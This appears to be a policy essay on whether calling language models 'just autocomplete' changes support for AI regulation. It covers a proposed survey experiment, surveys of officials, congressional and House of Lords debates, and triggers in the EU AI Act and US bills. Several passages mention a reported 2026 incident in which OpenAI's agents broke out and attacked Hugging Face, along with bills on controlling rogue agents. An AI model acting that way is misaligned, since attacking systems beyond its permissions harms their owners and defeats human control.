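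| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | A paragraph of the same length about something unrelated, such as the history of the typewriter |
| Prediction | A chatbot writes its answer by predicting one word after another, using patterns it learned from a huge amount of text |
| "Just" prediction | The same, plus: that is all it does, like the autocomplete on a phone, and it has no understanding or goals |
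| Prediction with abilities | The same as the second group, plus: further training has produced systems that can write software and work for hours without help |

Comparing the control group with the prediction group would show the effect of the claim that AI predicts text. That claim could easily increase worry among people who had imagined a database. Comparing the prediction group with the "just" group would show the effect of the dismissal. If the phrase works as people in policy debates assume, support for regulation should be lower in the "just" group. The last group would test whether people can accept that AI predicts text and still take it seriously, as Kelsey Piper hopes.

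The questions afterwards should measure perceived danger separately from support for rules. People could rate the danger from criminals who use AI separately from the danger of AI acting on its own, because calling AI "just autocomplete" bears mainly on the second. They should then rate specific frontier rules and specific deployment rules separately. Anyone who adopted the reasoning in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" would support a pause less and liability and disclosure rules more, and an average over all the rules would hide that change.

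To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on support, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in total. Judging by Pauketat and colleagues' results, the true effect could be smaller, and detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people, about 6,300 per group. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter and choose τ to match. Otherwise they will get inconclusive Bayes factors, as Hou and colleagues did for LLMs.

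Researchers should also ask participants how a chatbot works about a week before the experiment, using Searchlight's question and a "not sure" option. Asking on the same day would draw attention to the subject and might change the answers. The researchers could then compare people who thought a chatbot used a database, people who already knew that it predicts text, and people who had no idea. A second round of questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted. Some participants could see the phrase "just autocomplete" several times in between, as they would in ordinary life.

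## How lawmakers and officials describe AI

Lawmakers who think of AI as autocomplete could do more to block safety rules than voters who think the same. Several politicians have described language models as programs that predict text, but the clearest examples come from people who also wanted rules of some kind. American politicians who oppose new rules have mostly talked about China, economic growth and limited government.

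### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, with the same questions in each. The first reached 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved.

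The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later the figures were 22% and 55%. Perceived risk and support for regulation rose together, as surveys of the public would suggest, though Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats supported more of the proposed policies, so officials can evidently agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree about what the government should do.

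Many of the policies in the survey were economic, such as retraining, wage subsidies and higher corporate taxes. The questions about rules for AI itself mostly concerned deployment. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, and 72% backed regulation to make sure deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Smaller majorities wanted stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%) and audits of hiring systems for bias (52%). A universal basic income was rejected by 58%, so the officials were not agreeing to everything. Their support for regulating deployed systems doesn't show what they thought of testing models before release.

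Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. A majority (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. The main findings don't cover how the officials thought AI works, but many of them wanted to regulate a technology they didn't feel they understood.

### Members of Congress who don't use AI

Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, report that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told them in September that they had never or rarely used AI. One was Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who later sent a statement: "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." Senator Tim Kaine had mostly used a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong.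 He said he had read a lot about AI and could legislate on it without using it.

Some members of Congress who know AI well also want rules for it. Senator John Hickenlooper said he uses it "for everything", and by November he was calling for outside evaluation of AI companies' models. Representative Don Beyer, who went back to university to study machine learning, wants Congress to agree on a national framework. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI, warned in September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. These examples come from interviews for an article about non-users, so they can't show how common each combination of AI experience and policy view is.

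An anonymous Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues that low use of AI had contributed to a knee-jerk negative reaction to it among several of the senator's colleagues. People who worry about the autocomplete belief might instead expect lawmakers who don't use AI to be complacent. Inattention may be a bigger obstacle to legislation than any particular belief. In MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*, Beyer guessed that only about 25 of some 430 House members were following AI policy seriously, because most don't have technical backgrounds.

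### Text prediction in the official record

OpenAI's written testimony for a May 2023 Senate hearing, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, called its models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that work much like auto-complete on a smartphone, but on a larger and more complex scale. At the hearing, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license powerful models. By 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, points out that Congress had meanwhile shifted from discussing how to rein in AI to discussing how to build it out. Altman's models still produced text one token at a time, so how they work can't explain why he changed his mind about the rules.

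Comparing AI to autocomplete doesn't seem to have calmed the senators. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reported that senators and witnesses at that month's hearings generally agreed that AI should be regulated but differed on how. At the May hearing, Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that language models were like the invention of the internet and potentially far more significant (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). At a later hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said that the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*).

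Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses on how LLMs work and what to do about them. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), says that LLMs are designed to "learn relationships between pieces of data and predict sequences", and that they make things up partly because they are built around probability and plausibility instead of factual accuracy. The committee therefore accepted that LLMs work by prediction, but it did not accept that they can do little, since the report's next paragraph says they can perform a surprisingly wide range of useful tasks. The report also cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in its discussion of bias and other harms to society.

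The same committee recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and thought it would be naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It judged that a catastrophe killing more than 1,000 people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated, and thought it highly likely that such risks would not materialise within a decade.

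That last judgement relied on forecasts and on the limits of systems at the time. Stuart Russell had told the committee that current models couldn't make and carry out long-term plans, but also that he couldn't say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. The evidence on planning has changed since then, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the committee's timetable deserves less confidence now than in 2024.

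Lord Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee with an engineering degree, came closest to the parrot argument when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), he explained that LLMs predict sequences, and cited an AI expert's view that everything an LLM writes could be called a hallucination because it has no real knowledge or intelligence. He said that much of what people call artificial intelligence "is not yet intelligent", so people should be careful about trusting it, since a bad automated decision in healthcare could kill patients. He suggested safeguards, possibly including human back-up on site, and asked the minister what the government thought of mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. He also warned that legislating too far ahead of a technology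 can stifle innovation.

In the same debate, recorded in Hansard, the Labour peer Lord Knight said that AI could pose an extinction risk to humanity, which was not imminent but needed a regulatory response. He and Kamall described AI very differently but asked the minister similar questions about safety rules. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wanted any new tests to apply only to the largest and riskiest models, so that the tests wouldn't keep small companies out of the market.

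Lord Holmes, another Conservative, said during a debate in July 2023 that "AI is just the deployment of data". He argued that because the data belongs to the public, AI systems should have to explain their decisions (*Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Holmes). Eight months later he introduced his own AI regulation bill for debate, telling the Lords that it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). Westminster Brief lists him as leading another debate on the subject in June 2026. At the other extreme, the peer who opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 asked the government to protect humanity from extinction by superintelligence and feared it might have only five years to do so (Hansard, 2026).

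All of these speakers were taking part in debates about regulation, which probably attract people who think AI needs regulating. Peers who thought LLMs were too simple to worry about would have had little reason to attend, so some may exist who don't appear in the record.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

American politicians talked about AI much more in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. The table gives the positions of four of them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports Donald Trump's remarks, and Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* is an interview with Senator Mark Warner. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* covers Hawley's views, and Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* covers those of Representative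 Greg Casar.

| Politician | View of AI | Position on rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trump (Republican) | The claim that AI will take over and destroy the world is a "hoax" | Prefers voluntary commitments |
| Warner (Democrat) | Talk of extinction is "over the top", but swarms of agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital | Safety standards by the end of the year |
| Hawley (Republican) | AI agents are "a product"; doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence | Liability for companies and users who are reckless |
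| Casar (Democrat) | Models are too powerful to control properly | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

Trump and Warner both dismiss talk of extinction, but Warner wants legislation because he takes lesser disasters seriously. Hawley's proposal would make a company pay for recklessly designing an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room, whatever the agent is. He also suspects that executives use predictions of doom to avoid blame, and he rejected their requests for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

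Opponents of new rules rarely argue that AI is too weak to need them. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump considers the industry critical for global competition and an engine for the stock market. That is closer to Marc Andreessen's position, that AI is powerful and safe, than to the autocomplete view. Ralph Norman, a Republican congressman, told Reuters that he was "for limited government". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that members at a Senate hearing on 30 September split over whether slowing down would give China the lead. Persuading these politicians that LLMs are more than autocomplete would not address their stated objections, and might even strengthen the one about China.

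### Does talk of unstoppable AI weaken the demand for rules?

In a December 2026 article in The Contrarian, a writer from the FrameWorks Institute argues that supporters of regulation often undermine their own case by making AI sound unstoppable. Senator Ruben Gallego had said that the Senate and House "cannot match the speed of it", and Senator Chris Van Hollen had said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. The writer says such talk makes AI companies seem untouchable and leaves people feeling defeated before the debate begins.

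The article also objects to describing AI as if it were human. It says that policymakers spoke of the Hugging Face agents like characters from *Terminator 2*, with emotions and motives. People who think this way try to keep the agents out or punish them, when they should be looking at the companies that build them. FrameWorks recommends saying that people make these products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that policymakers can hold the makers in check.

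This account of how language might affect policy is plausible, but the politicians' own behaviour doesn't support it well. The two quoted senators were complaining that Congress is slow, not that nobody can control AI. Van Hollen concluded that Congress should speed up. In CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action to deal with "urgent matter"*, he calls AI's rapid development "extremely dangerous for humanity" and asks Congress to make companies liable for harm. He also wants it to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their successors beyond people's ability to intervene.

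IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) adds that, while campaigning to lead the Senate Democrats, Van Hollen promised to pursue safety legislation within 100 days. His plan included mandatory independent evaluations and liability for risks that arise during a model's development. He also endorsed Senate rule changes that would bring some bipartisan bills to a vote faster. Casar went further, arguing for a pause because models can't be properly controlled.

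Hawley's investigation also combined human-like language about AI with scrutiny of companies. His letter to Altman described "rogue" behaviour by the agents, but it called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests and asked the company 16 detailed questions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. His subcommittee called its hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", but Hawley spent much of it arguing that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. His statement "They're a product" is almost exactly what FrameWorks would like politicians to say.

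The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, fits the institute's complaint better. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines to help organisations track AI agents and monitor what they do. The guidelines would mostly address the agents' behaviour, but would also cover how to verify who built them.

FrameWorks is mainly concerned with the public, and politicians who are already writing bills are the people least likely to have given up on regulating AI. Talk of a glacial Senate could add to many Americans' doubts that the government can regulate it effectively. So far, though, those doubts have not reduced demand for regulation, which rose in Navigator's polling over a period that included a summer of headlines about rogue agents. That rise doesn't prove that the headlines helped, and support might have risen further with better messages. According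 to the article, the institute's research found messages that shift thinking across party lines, but the article gives no figures and names no official who mentioned *Terminator*. FrameWorks has not published how its own definitions affect support for policies.

### What triggers the duties in laws and bills

In a 2023 speech, Lord Holmes advised against defining AI too tightly and suggested focusing on outcomes. Laws and bills on advanced AI mostly follow this approach, so legislators can vote for them without agreeing on what an LLM is.

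The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which may be "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A program that only predicts text can therefore fall under the Act, whether or not it understands what it writes. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, much as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors demanded in 2023. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

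The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, one of the largest models when Bender and colleagues were writing their paper, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the Act's threshold. Bender and colleagues worried about harms such as bias and leaked personal data, which models far below the threshold can cause, so people who share their concerns need the Act's other provisions more than this one.

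The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of its ability, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. "It only predicts text" would be a weak argument, because systemic risk under the Act depends on what the model can do.

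American proposals use various triggers. The table gives five, as WLRN and Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) describe them.

| Proposal | What it would cover | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | AI developers, according to their revenue and resources | Audits, and possible suspension of development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
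| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Frontier LLMs before deployment | The Energy Department would receive detailed information and judge whether "adverse scenarios" are likely |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies developing advanced AI systems | They would have to keep a way of suspending or shutting down those systems |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | AI agents | Federal guidelines on finding and controlling them |
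| Bill planned by Casar and Bernie Sanders | Systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or are capable enough to dominate humans | A permanent ban |

Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and says it would let the government nationalise a model it considered too dangerous. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, two more proposals from late 2026, are also based on evaluations and dangerous capabilities. None of the triggers in the table requires an AI system to be conscious or to understand language.

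A legislator's view of AI matters most for the ban on superintelligence. Someone who accepts the ability claim, that systems built this way can never match human thinking, would see the ban as pointless but also as costing nothing, since it would be expensive only if its supporters were right about where the technology is going.

Beliefs about AI could matter again once a law is in force, because officials would have to apply these tests. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the commerce secretary would decide whether a company's actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary might act too late if they thought of LLMs as harmless text predictors, or too soon if they believed every story about rogue agents. The bill would also allow the government to license independent organisations to assess AI companies, which would give the secretary better evidence than a general description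 of the technology.
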